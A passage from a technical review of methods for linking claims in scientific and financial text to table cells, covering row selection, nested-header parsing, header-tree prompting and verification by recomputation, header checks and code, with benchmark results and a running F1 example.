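Irrelevant text therefore seems to affect large models much less than it used to, at least in inputs of up to tens of thousands of tokens. Opus 4.7's trouble with two-statement questions suggests that models have improved less at combining scattered evidence. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and may handle both problems better.

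### Selecting rows and columns first

One remedy is to shorten the input. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from a new prompt that contained only the copy and the question. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

A program can choose which rows and columns of a table to give the model. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two methods. For a question such as the price of one car, it gives the model the rows that best match the question's wording and short summaries of the columns, using up to 2,000 tokens in all. For a question such as the average price of Toyotas made after 2015, it calculates the average over the full table and gives the model the result, using up to 600 tokens. In the paper's example, 1,284 of 48,213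 cars meet the conditions, far too many to fit in a short prompt. The system chooses between the two methods using simple rules about the question's wording.

Across tables of different sizes, the average prompt was about 900 to 1,700 tokens long. Truncation, which keeps the start of the table and drops the rest, used 15,000 to 24,000. The table below gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Questions | Truncation | Selected rows only | TableRouter |
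|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups (TQA-Bench) | 66.2% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| Database questions (BirdQA-R) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| Mixed questions (DataBench) | 31.2% | 26.7% | 42.4% |

Selecting rows helped with lookups but barely helped with database questions, which often require a count or a total. Most of the gain on database questions came from the calculations. Truncation is also a weak baseline because it drops every row past the cutoff and still gives the model a long input.

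Models can make errors even when a short input contains the right rows. Bolourani and colleagues tested models on 45 questions, nearly all of them about counts, and supplied every row needed in under 2,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40% correctly, and 80% when the prompt also included the calculated statistics. The newer Qwen3.5-9B answered 86.7% correctly from the rows alone.

Readers can't tell from a calculated result which cells it came from, so for linking, the tool would also have to record the rows that met the conditions. Indexing a large table is also slow (almost 14 minutes for the largest one tested), so it makes sense only if many questions or claims concern the same table.

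### When selection removes a needed cell

Selection helps only if it keeps the evidence. Suppose a model reads the right cells 90% of the time from a full table and 98% of the time from a short selection. If the selection step loses the evidence for more than about 8% of claims, the tool does worse than it would with the full table. Ghaffari and colleagues describe the same trade-off between fewer distractors and a greater risk of missing evidence.

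If the running table had 300 rows, a model given the full table might misread the baseline's score by taking it from the wrong column. If the selection step kept only the rows matching "our model", the baseline's row would be missing and the model couldn't cite 78.0. The best link it could return would be 82.2 alone, which is a false-negative link. A critic given the same selection couldn't detect the omission, because every value in the response would match the rows it received.

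Shortening an input carelessly can remove evidence the model needs, and a stronger model can't make up for that. Arjmandi also cut the BABILong inputs to a quarter of their length by removing the middle, whatever it contained. This deleted at least one of the hidden statements in 99.2% of the inputs. GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%, although removing only irrelevant text had not lowered it.

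A selection step that considers the question makes fewer such mistakes, but it still makes some. On the lookup questions, a version of TableRouter that favored calculations scored 64.0%, because the calculations took the place of rows that the model needed. A version that always selected rows and column summaries scored 79.8%. TableRouter's own rules scored 75.9%, so they sometimes made the wrong choice too. On a wider mix of questions about the same tables, these rules scored 44.2% overall, compared with 49.0% for always selecting rows and summaries. They were much better at counts but more than 20 points worse at averages and differences, and the running claim is about a difference.

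## Why nested headers and merged cells cause misreadings

Even a small table can mislead a model if its headers are nested. In the running example, two columns are named "F1", and only the header above each one shows which holds the test scores. If software drops or misplaces that outer header, the numbers are still correct, but the model can't reliably tell which are test scores.

### The running example without its top row

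This is the running table in CSV, without its top header row:

```
,F1,Accuracy,F1,Accuracy
Baseline,80.0,81.8,78.0,82.5
Ours,83.5,86.0,82.2,84.9
```

The claim is still that our model beats the baseline by 4.2 points of F1 on the test set, but the table doesn't show which scores are from the test set. A language model that takes the first F1 column links the claim to 83.5 and 80.0, which are Dev scores. These differ by 3.5 points, not 4.2, so the language model rejects a true claim.

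A more careful model might try both F1 columns, find a difference of 4.2 in the second, and return the right link. But this works only because the claim is true. If the text falsely said "3.5 points of F1 on the test set", the same search would find 3.5 in the first F1 column and accept the claim.

In the next version, every cell carries its full header path:

```
Baseline; Dev > F1: 80.0
Baseline; Dev > Accuracy: 81.8
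Baseline; Test > F1: 78.0
Baseline; Test > Accuracy: 82.5
Ours; Dev > F1: 83.5
Ours; Dev > Accuracy: 86.0
Ours; Test > F1: 82.2
Ours; Test > Accuracy: 84.9
```

Only 78.0 and 82.2 now match "F1 on the test set". The drawback is length, because the eight scores need 24 labels instead of the original table's eight.

### Layouts that need more than two labels

In a simple grid, one row label and one column label identify a cell, but many real tables are more complex. In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) used a language model to sort 41,090 tables from recent scientific papers. The model classed 64.0% as simple grids, 24.2% as having a few merged cells, and 11.7% as having complex merging or nesting.

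A merged cell covers several columns or rows, as Dev and Test each cover two columns. If a parser loses the width of these cells, the later ones shift left. Test then sits above the Dev accuracy scores, and the last two columns have no outer header. The false claim that our model gained 4.2 points of accuracy on the test set would seem true, because 86.0 − 81.8 = 4.2, but the real gain is 2.4.

Row labels can also be nested, often by indentation, which is easily lost in conversion. *Orthogonal Hierarchical Decomposition for Structure-Aware Table Understanding with Large Language Models* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a table of travel allowances in which the label "Other cities" appears under several Chinese provinces. Under Heilongjiang, it means every city in that province except Harbin. A model that ignores the province can easily pick the wrong "Other cities" row. Ahsan and colleagues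 found this kind of error in their tests, where the wrong cell often met only part of the question's condition.

Headers can also appear partway down a table. Another of Cao and colleagues' examples lists percentages for 1996, 2007 and 2016, then has the header "Details in 2007" above a breakdown by education. One question asks for the share with less than a bachelor's degree in the first half of 2007. The answer is 67 − 55 = 12. A model that attached the breakdown to 2016, the row just above it, would calculate 75 − 55 = 20.

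*RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more layouts. In some tables, full-width cells divide the rows into sections, and one section may be the total of the others. A model that adds up the whole column then counts everything twice. Other tables repeat the same set of columns side by side, so a table with five kinds of column seems to have ten.

### Errors before the language model sees the table

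A parser can damage the structure of a table before any linking starts. Horn and Keuper tested 21 parsers on 451 tables from scientific papers. They placed the tables in newly generated PDFs so that they had the exact source of each one. A language model scored each parsed table from 0 to 10, mainly on whether a reader could still match every value to its headers. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings.

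| Parser | Simple tables | Complex tables |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.58 | 9.49 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | 8.92 | 9.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.23 | 7.67 |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.19 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 7.45 | 4.20 |

The best parsers handled complex tables about as well as simple ones, while others did much worse. Even the Gemini 3 models sometimes misaligned merged cells or attached values to the wrong headers. The PDFs were clean, so scans would probably produce more errors.

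Models with similar average scores can make different kinds of errors, and the difference matters for linking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.02 because it often left out whole tables, though it copied the others almost perfectly. GPT-5 mini averaged 7.14 but made partial errors in many tables. Readers can notice when a table is missing because it produces no links, but a table with partial errors can produce wrong links that look normal.

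Older ways of scoring parsers can miss such damage because they measure how much of the text and markup matches, so a lost minus sign, which changes one character, barely affects the score. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets penalties by how badly an error could mislead a reader. Swapped column headers count as critical and should lower a page's score by at least 10 points out of 100. By this standard, the best document parser scored 90.1 and the best general vision model 85.7, though these scores cover text, charts and forms as well as tables. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser.

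A language model could in principle notice the damage and repair it. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested this on Wikipedia tables that they had damaged in ways a person could recognize and undo. These are the accuracies when the models read the table as Markdown and couldn't run code:

| Damage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
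|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Some rows shifted sideways | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Some columns shifted up or down | 26.2% | 37.7% |
| Separate cells, rows or columns fused | 43.2% | 70.5% |
| One entry split across rows or columns | 87.1% | 93.3% |

Each type of damage had only 31 to 95 questions, but the models' weakness on shifted columns is clear. A row shifted sideways may put a name in a column of numbers, which looks wrong, whereas a column shifted down by one row still has a plausible value in every cell. With a warning that the table might be damaged, Opus 4.6 rose only to 44.3% on shifted columns, and GPT-5.4 fell to 23.0%.

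The good results for sideways shifts may not hold for tables of scores. In the running example, all four columns contain numbers between 78 and 86, so a header shifted over the wrong column would not look out of place.

### How well models read nested headers

*Hierarchical structure understanding in complex tables with VLLMs* (Bindini, Giovannini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out from an image of a table which headers belong under which. The dataset, CHiTab, contains only tables from scientific articles in which one merged header lies under another, about 2.5% of the collection they were drawn from. A header counts as the parent of one just below it if it is wider and covers that header completely.

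The running table is too simple for CHiTab, but it would qualify if a header such as "Results" covered both Dev and Test. The CHiTab questions would then be how many immediate sub-headings "Results" has (two) and how many columns of values lie under it (four). Only the exact number counts as correct.

| Model | Sub-headings | Columns of values |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Vision 3.2 2B | 55.3% | 26.5% |
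| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.5% | 34.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 78.6% | 73.0% |

Bindini and colleagues conclude that models without special training identify about half of the direct parent-child links. This is probably too generous, because the correct answers to the sub-heading questions average only 2.41. If every heading in the test covers at least two columns, as the selection rules suggest, no answer can be below two, so at least 59% of the answers must be exactly two. A program that always answered "two" would then beat all four models without special training.

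The models' answers also depended on irrelevant wording in the prompt. In a preliminary test, Qwen2.5-VL got 62.3% of the sub-heading questions right when offered 1,000 euros, but 42.6% when the prompt was especially polite.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL with a single pass through about 19,000 tables raised its average over the two kinds of question from 43.7% to 75.8%. Part of the gain on questions about sub-headings could come from learning that the answer is usually two. The gain on questions about columns of values is more convincing, because those answers vary more.

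The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 29 people, who saw only the questions and the table images. They averaged 63.2%, while Mistral, the best model on those questions, scored 48.1%. No question got the same answer from all 29 people, and nobody had explained the terms to them, so some of their errors may reflect unclear questions. The study gives no score for the fine-tuned model on these 20 questions, so it doesn't show whether that model beats people.

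Newer models would probably do better. On Huang and colleagues' real-world table images, GPT-4o answered 5.7% of questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.9%. But that test mixes many skills and doesn't measure header reading separately.

One might expect models to do worse on datasets with nested headers than on flat ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, tested 16 open models on 500 questions from each of several datasets, with the tables in Markdown:

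| Model | WikiTableQuestions (flat) | HiTab (nested) | AITQA (nested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 49.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 53.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6% | 68.8% | 83.6% |
| Table-R1-8B (trained on table tasks) | 60.4% | 74.0% | 78.6% |

These models mostly did better on the nested tables, but the datasets also ask different questions, so the results don't show that nesting is harmless. To measure its effect, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only how they present the headers.

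### What happens inside the model

Wang, Qin and colleagues also studied how attention to a table changes across the series of layers in which a language model processes text. In the early layers, attention spread across the whole table. In the middle layers it narrowed to a few relevant cells, and in the late layers those cells had more influence on the answer. For example, when the question was which nation won the most gold medals, the middle layers focused on the cell "China" and the header "Gold".

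To check that these phases matter, the researchers blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter did little harm to Llama-based models but a lot to Qwen-based ones.

They then looked at 200 lookup questions, counting a cell as found if it was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers. Among the wrong answers, the correct cell was not found in 52.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 74.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the rest, the model found the correct cell but still answered incorrectly. However, this test is easy to pass in a small table like the running table, which has only 16 non-empty cells.

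The study doesn't show how a model combines an outer header with an inner one. In the running example, strong attention to "F1" would not be enough, because the model also has to connect the right F1 column with Test.

The choice between Markdown and HTML usually changed accuracy by only one or two points. HTML can record merged cells, which could help with nested headers, but the researchers converted their HTML tables from Markdown, so the merged cells may already have been lost.

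### Giving the model the header structure

Wu and colleagues tried to make models work out the headers before answering. Their benchmark, RealHiTBench, has 708 complex tables and 3,752 questions, and they tested 25 models on it. Their method, TreeThinker, uses prompts alone:

1. The model lists every header with its level and the rows or columns it covers. For the running table, Test is a level 0 header covering score columns 3 to 4, and the second F1 is a level 1 header covering column 3.
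2. It places each header under the nearest higher one whose range contains it, so the second F1 goes under Test.
3. It splits the question into keywords and matches them to headers.
4. It reads the matching part of the table and works toward an answer over several rounds.

Each score below is the average of the exact-match and partial-match scores for tables given as text. Each pair shows the result first without TreeThinker, then with it. The "changed structure" questions repeat a question after part of the table's structure has changed.

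| Model | Fact checking | Numerical reasoning | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6 → 68.5 | 44.4 → 59.2 | 67.1 → 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 → 66.9 | 42.8 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 69.1 |
| o1 | 70.6 → 75.8 | 63.1 → 65.6 | 78.7 → 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.2 → 79.2 | 71.4 → 71.2 | 83.7 → 84.6 |

With TreeThinker, GPT-4o and Llama gained about 15 points on numerical reasoning, while the two reasoning models, tested on a sample of 500 questions, gained little or nothing. Reasoning models may already work out the headers, or much of the gain may come from working in several rounds, which they do anyway. Removing the header tree lowered the average scores of GPT-4o and Llama by about 8 points each, so the tree seems to help. However, Wu and colleagues also used a tree-based method to prepare the reference answers, which might favor TreeThinker, although people checked those answers.

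*Beyond Linearization* (2026) compares table formats using the same reasoning method and the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy on RealHiTBench was 49.2% with flat Markdown and 53.1% with headers recovered by TreeThinker. This gain of about 4 points is probably a better estimate of how much the header structure itself helps.

Cao and colleagues' method, orthogonal hierarchical decomposition (OHD), starts with a table whose cells are already labeled as column headers, row headers or data. It then builds one tree for the column headers and another for the row headers.

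1. The program sorts the column headers from top to bottom and left to right.
2. For each header, it searches back through the earlier ones for a parent. The parent must lie above the header and cover all its columns, and a language model must agree that the two belong together in meaning. The program takes the nearest header that passes.
3. It attaches each data cell to a header above it. If a second header interrupts the column, as "Details in 2007" does, cells above the interruption stay with the first header and cells below it go to the second.
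4. It builds the row tree in the same way, with rows and columns swapped.
5. It writes out each value with its path in both trees, once with the column path first and once with the row path first.
6. A language model turns the two versions into a single text suited to the question.

For the second F1 in the running example, the search skips the Accuracy and F1 headers under Dev, which are in the same row, and stops at Test. The value 82.2 then gets the column path Test, F1 and the row path Ours, as in the second version of the table above.

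With Qwen2-72B, OHD gave exactly correct answers to 69.3% of the questions in AITQA and 60.2% in HiTab. ST-Raptor, an earlier method that relies mainly on layout, scored 60.6% and 53.9%. Without the check on meaning in step 2, OHD's score fell by about 6 points on each dataset, so position alone was not enough to place every header.

Cao and colleagues also report gains of 44 to 53 points on HiTab over giving models the raw table in Markdown, but that baseline looks far too low. Qwen2-72B scored 16.5% with raw Markdown but 53.4% in another test, which replaced the header paths with Markdown and kept the rest of the method the same. In that test, using header paths instead of Markdown added about 7 points on HiTab and 16 on AITQA. Wang, Qin and colleagues found that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4% on their HiTab sample with plain Markdown, which also suggests that the baseline is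 too low.

The header paths that OHD adds lengthen the input, which can cancel out the benefit. TableLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tables, scored 64.7% on HiTab without OHD and 63.6% with it, because some inputs became too long and were cut off at the end. OHD also depends on the labels it starts from. If an earlier step labeled "Details in 2007" as data, the program would have no second header to attach the breakdown to, and the 2007 figures would no longer be linked to their year.

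## Checking a link by recomputing the claim and restating the cells

A program can test a link by repeating the claim's arithmetic with the linked cells. The running claim is that our model beats the baseline by 4.2 F1 points on the test set. If a language model links this claim to the Dev F1 scores, the program gets 83.5 − 80.0 = 3.5 and flags the link. If the language model instead links it to the Dev accuracy scores, the program gets 86.0 − 81.8 = 4.2 and passes the link, although both cells are wrong. To catch that error, the program must also check the headers.

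A mismatch can also mean that the claim is false. Suppose the paper mistakenly reported a difference of 5.5 points. The correct cells would fail the test, and software that then tried other cells would find 83.5 − 78.0 = 5.5, which compares the paper's Dev score with the baseline's Test score. The reader would see a link that seems to confirm the mistake. It's safer to keep the original link and show the mismatch.

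The program should also take its numbers from the table, because the model may have misquoted them. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cite each cell by row, column and value, and counts a citation as correct only if all three match a reference cell. Without reference cells, a program can still look up the cited position and compare the values, but this would not catch a score copied correctly from the wrong column.

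### Rounding, units and percentages

When the test checks a difference, it has to allow an error of one unit in the last digit, because the cells hold rounded values. Scores reported as 82.2 and 78.0 could really be 82.249 and 77.951, which differ by 4.298, and authors who subtracted before rounding would correctly write 4.3. With this allowance, the test accepts 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. Requiring exact equality would reject even 4.2, because computers store most decimals approximately and Python gives 82.2 − 78.0 as 4.200000000000003.

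Vaguer claims need a wider tolerance, so more wrong links pass the check. If the text said "about 4 points", any difference from 3.5 to 4.5 would fit. Seven of the 28 possible pairs of scores in the running table differ by an amount in that range, including the Dev F1 scores that the more precise claim ruled out.

A narrow tolerance can reject good claims. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans the calculation, a second carries it out and a third verifies the result. The verifier rejected a claim that a company's credit facility had increased to $750 million, because the evidence showed $460 million drawn and $269.2 million available, a total of $729.2 million, which is 2.8% lower. The paper counts this as excessive strictness. But 729.2 rounds to 750 only to the nearest 50. The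 sum may also be the wrong calculation, since part of a credit facility can be neither drawn nor available, and changing the tolerance wouldn't resolve that.

Units are easier to handle. Jiang and colleagues run the model's calculation and the reference calculation, remove formatting symbols, convert percentages and units, and compare the results. This lets 0.054 match 5.4%, and 1,250 in a column headed "$ millions" match $1.25 billion. The unit is often in a header or caption, though, so the conversion fails if the parser loses the header.

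Percentages and percentage points require different formulas. The gain in the running claim is 4.2 points, or 5.4% of the baseline's score. Authors sometimes confuse the two, as in the earlier sentence about the MLP baseline, and a strict check would then flag a correct link as an error. A lenient check could try both formulas and record which one fits, but this makes wrong cells more likely to match by coincidence.

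### Checking the headers

A header check compares each linked cell's header path with the words of the claim. For "F1 on the test set", the column path must include both F1 and Test. The score 86.0 fails because its path, (Dev, Accuracy), includes neither. The check also requires one cell from the row for our model and one from the baseline's row, so it would flag a link to 82.2 alone.

Together, the two checks help locate an error. If the headers match but the number doesn't, the paper may contain a mistake, or the program may have used the wrong formula. If both checks fail, the link is probably wrong.

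An example from Saha and colleagues shows why recomputation isn't enough on its own. A mining company's table gives water use from 2017 to 2023, first for all operations and then for mining operations alone. The claim is that reused water made up 55.82% of operational water use over the whole period. Both sections give the same reused-water figures for every year, so the totals give 1,099,107 / 1,968,929 = 55.82% whichever reused-water row the model cites. Only the header above the row shows which row is correct. If the model had taken both totals from the mining section, the result would have been 74.8%, and recomputation would have caught the error.

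The simplest header check needs no language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu et al., 2026) describes a commercial system that looks for an extracted value near an expected label, such as "Total:" on an invoice. This check suits forms better than tables with nested headers. In the running table, the nearest label above both 83.5 and 82.2 is "F1", so the program would also have to read the outer header to tell them apart.

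Matching words exactly is too strict, because a claim may use "held-out data" where the table uses "Test". A language model can recognize that these mean the same thing, but it can also accept a false match. The sentence "our model beats the baseline by 4.2 points" names no measure or dataset, so the Test F1 scores and the Dev accuracy scores pass both checks. A human reader couldn't choose between them from that sentence either.

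### How TraceBack finds the cells

Recomputing a claim requires knowing which role each cell plays in the calculation. TraceBack, Anvekar and colleagues' system, provides much of this information by splitting the problem into smaller questions. It starts from a question and an answer. In the running example, these could be "By how much does our model beat the baseline on test F1?" and "4.2 points".

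1. **Column selection.** A language model lists the columns needed to reach the answer, including any whose values the answer doesn't quote. For a question about how long an event lasted, these would be the start time and the end time. Here it's the F1 column under Test.
2. **Row filtering.** The model writes conditions in the style of a database query, which keep only the rows it needs, Baseline and Ours.
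3. **Sub-questions.** The model splits the question into "What is our model's test F1?" and "What is the baseline's test F1?" A separate, smaller language model checks the facts generated at this step.
4. **Cell grounding.** The model gives the position of the cell that answers each sub-question, 82.2 for the first and 78.0 for the second.
5. **Final mapping.** The model connects the cells to phrases in the answer, so "4.2 points" points to both scores.

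An earlier system, *MATSA* (Mathur, Siu and colleagues, 2024), linked claims only to rows and columns, not individual cells. It made more use of the headers, though, because a language model first wrote a description of every row and column that included all the levels of its headers.

Anvekar and colleagues compared TraceBack with four other methods on CiteBench, their human-labeled dataset. Each entry below gives cell precision, then recall, in percent.

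| Method | ToTTo | FetaQA | AITQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with examples | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| Row search, then GPT-4o | 39.8 / 37.0 | 52.1 / 46.2 | 32.0 / 66.7 |
| GenerationPrograms | 29.4 / 13.6 | 50.8 / 15.7 | 30.3 / 67.1 |
| Inseq | 42.7 / 53.8 | 56.5 / 44.2 | 19.2 / 97.1 |
| TraceBack, reduced, with Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 39.6 | 75.4 / 42.3 | 73.7 / 80.6 |
| TraceBack with GPT-4o | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

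The row search finds the ten rows most similar to the question and answer. GenerationPrograms turns the table into sentences and writes a program that combines them. Inseq measures how much each cell influences a model's output. On AITQA, it found almost every correct cell, but four out of five cells it returned were wrong.

The sub-questions matter a great deal. Without them, TraceBack's precision fell from 74.2% to 56.0% on ToTTo and from 89.8% to 65.4% on FetaQA.

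TraceBack's precision is good except on AITQA, where the problem seems to lie in how its steps interact. Removing the selection of columns and rows raised precision there to 86.3%, but two variants that kept the selection did almost as well. One wrote the sub-questions before selecting columns and rows, and reached 85.4%. The other handled the sub-questions one at a time and reached 86.0%. The published results don't explain why the original combination of steps does worse.

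TraceBack also takes the answer as given. If the answer were wrongly "5.5 points", the system would still look for cells to support it. A tool would have to recompute the result afterward to detect the mistake.

### Turning cells back into statements

Anvekar and colleagues also propose FairScore, which estimates the quality of a link without human labels. It turns the linked cells into sentences and compares them with the answer:

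1. A language model turns each linked cell into a short statement, using its column header and, if necessary, its row label. The cell 82.2 becomes "Ours has a test F1 of 82.2".
2. A language model splits the answer into the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
3. A language model compares the two lists and decides, for each pair, whether the cell's statement supports the answer's statement.

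Let *a* be the number of answer statements that at least one cell supports, and *b* the number that no cell supports. Let *c* be the number of cell statements that match something in the answer, and *d* the number that don't. Then

recall = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

precision = *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Restating the cells would show that the link to the Dev accuracy scores is wrong, because "Ours has a development accuracy of 86.0" is not about F1 on the test set. But comparing the claim with one restated cell at a time suits quoted values better than calculated ones. Neither "Ours has a test F1 of 82.2" nor the baseline's score shows by itself that our model is 4.2 points ahead, so a strict judge would give the correct link zero for both precision and recall. Comparing the claim with both statements at once would avoid this.

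FairScore does tend to score too low. When Anvekar and colleagues applied it to the cells that people had selected, which should score close to 100%, it gave 83.2% precision and 88.3% recall. These are its estimates for TraceBack's links, next to the scores based on human labels:

| Dataset | Precision, FairScore | Precision, human labels | Recall, FairScore | Recall, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
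| ToTTo | 58.8% | 74.5% | 56.4% | 67.3% |
| FetaQA | 73.5% | 89.8% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| AITQA | 48.1% | 52.4% | 57.3% | 95.7% |

This bias varies from 4 to 38 points, so it can change how methods rank, which a constant bias would not. The researchers conclude that FairScore still ranks methods correctly, but their own figures don't fully support this. On ToTTo, the single prompt had the lowest precision of the six methods by human labels, at 14.5%, but the third highest by FairScore, at 30.8%. FairScore did place both versions of TraceBack well above the other methods on every dataset. It can therefore detect large differences between systems, but it's too unreliable for deciding whether to show a particular link.

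If a check tests only whether the cited cells support a statement, a model can also pass it by citing far too many cells. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, who trained small models to cite cells at each reasoning step, penalized this. A step gets full credit for up to three cells, less for four to seven, and none for eight or more. Without the penalty, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. However, a fixed limit can penalize correct links. A claim that one system is the best of ten needs ten scores, so a correct link that cited them all in one step would get no credit.

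The experiments also show that answer quality is a poor guide to citation quality. Removing the reward for citing cells that support the reasoning lowered Qwen 7B's support score from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers improved slightly.

### Splitting the claim into smaller parts

Many claims contain several assertions. Checking "Our model beats the baseline by 4.2 points of F1 and 2.4 points of accuracy on the test set" takes two subtractions, and a mistake in one shouldn't cast doubt on the other. A tool that splits the claim first can check each part separately.

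*SciLens* separates the parts of a claim that a table must prove, such as values, rankings and directions, from background such as motives and explanations. It requires exact numbers to match and marks approximate wording separately, so that a later stage can judge whether the size is reasonable. This would help with the credit facility example above. In the system that Saha and colleagues tested, a verifier also rejected a correct claim about a 40.6% rise in revenue because the evidence didn't mention the "intense competition" described in the same sentence.

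Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, train models to check a claim in a fixed sequence of steps. The model interprets the claim and plans a series of subgoals. For each subgoal, it finds the relevant cells, reasons about them and summarizes the result. It then combines the summaries into a verdict. The reasoning draws on a few basic "atomic skills", which cover the meaning of terms, the structure of the table, calculation, and cause and effect.

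The researchers trained several models on 350 examples, all from machine learning. After training, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on financial claims rose from 63.1% to 85.7%, matching GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. GPT-4o still beat every trained model on claims from machine learning, materials science and medicine, perhaps partly because it had written the claims.

The trained models did better on SciTab, where the best one scored 70.1% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. GPT-4o's score looks too low, given its macro-F1 of 88.0 on SciTab claims in the *Table-Text Alignment* experiments.

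People also examined 100 failed attempts each from the trained DeepSeek model and GPT-4o. The trained model skipped fewer steps and made fewer errors that carried over from one step to the next. But the main results are for verdicts, so they don't show how often the model found the right cells for each subgoal.

### Running code or SQL

A model can find the right cells and still get the wrong result. Jiang and colleagues gave two versions of a small model the correct supporting facts for questions about company accounts, and each still got about 20% wrong. Running the calculation as a program prevents arithmetic slips. In Saha and colleagues' sample calculation for the water claim, the total of 1,099,107 becomes 1,999,107 in the next step, but the result is still given as 55.82%. This may only be a misprint, and a reader could easily overlook it. A program running the printed formula would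 get 101.5%.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such programs are when language models write them. Four open models wrote statements about small artificial tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", and then wrote a Python function to check each one. When writing the function, the model had the column names but not the values, so it had to fetch the values by column name and couldn't copy a wrong number into the code.

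People then judged about 2,400 of the statements and agreed with the programs on 91.2%. The programs rejected 172 true statements and accepted 39 false ones. These figures imply that about 28% of the rejections were wrong, compared with 2% of the acceptances. The second figure is low partly because 80% of the statements were true.

Agreement ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and some rejected "X or Y" when only one was false. In at least eight cases the function reported no violations but still returned "false". The tables had only 15 rows and one header row, so the study doesn't test whether a program can find the right column under nested headers.

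On published claims, code helps with some datasets and not others. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares four ways of checking claims. These are GPT-4o's accuracies with basic instructions:

| Method | PubHealthTab | SciTab | TabFact | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 90.6% | 65.0% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 87.8% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
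| Reasoning with SQL queries | 88.3% | 64.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Python code | 87.2% | 63.4% | 90.2% | 89.3% |

SQL and Python gave slightly higher accuracy than step-by-step reasoning on TabFact, which has claims about Wikipedia tables, but lower accuracy on SciTab. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. Scientific claims often use words such as "significant" that a program can't test without a definition. In a sample of 20 SciTab errors that Qwen3-32B made with Python, 14 involved vague claims, missing information or wrong labels in the dataset, and the other six involved faulty code.

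The models in this comparison also tended to copy cell values directly into the code. A program that begins with "ours = 83.5" and "baseline = 80.0" will subtract correctly but still use the Dev scores. Adding rules to the prompt with an automatic method raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy with Python on SciTab from 58.0% to 69.2%, about the same as its best result with step-by-step reasoning. By contrast, GPT-4o gained at most 1.6 points with Python on SciTab.

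Newer models may need less help deciding whether a table supports or refutes a claim. Jiang and colleagues report TabFact accuracies of 93.7% for GPT-5.5, 92.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. These scores don't measure whether the models used the right cells.

### Mistakes that the checks share with the link

The table below shows three checks applied to wrong links for the running claim. It assumes that restating uses the full header paths and compares all the cells together with the claim.

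| Error | Recomputation | Header check | Restating the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the Dev F1 scores | detects (3.5) | detects | detects |
| Link to the Dev accuracy scores | misses (4.2) | detects | detects |
| Link to 82.2 alone | detects (nothing to subtract) | detects | detects |
| Link to the whole Test block | misses if it subtracts the right two cells | detects | detects |
| Parser swapped Dev and Test, so the link goes to the Dev F1 scores | detects (3.5) | misses | detects only if the comparison includes the subtraction |

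In the last row, the header check uses the same damaged headers as the link, and the restated cells repeat them. Only the arithmetic reveals the problem, because the numbers are intact. Restating the cells therefore helps only if the model that compares them with the claim also subtracts them correctly.

A language model that checks its own work can repeat its own misunderstanding in a similar way. Saha and colleagues ran their system without a verifier, with the same model as the verifier, and with a separate model, GPT-20B. These are macro-F1 scores for verdicts on SciTab:

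| Model that plans and calculates | No verifier | Same model | GPT-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 235B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

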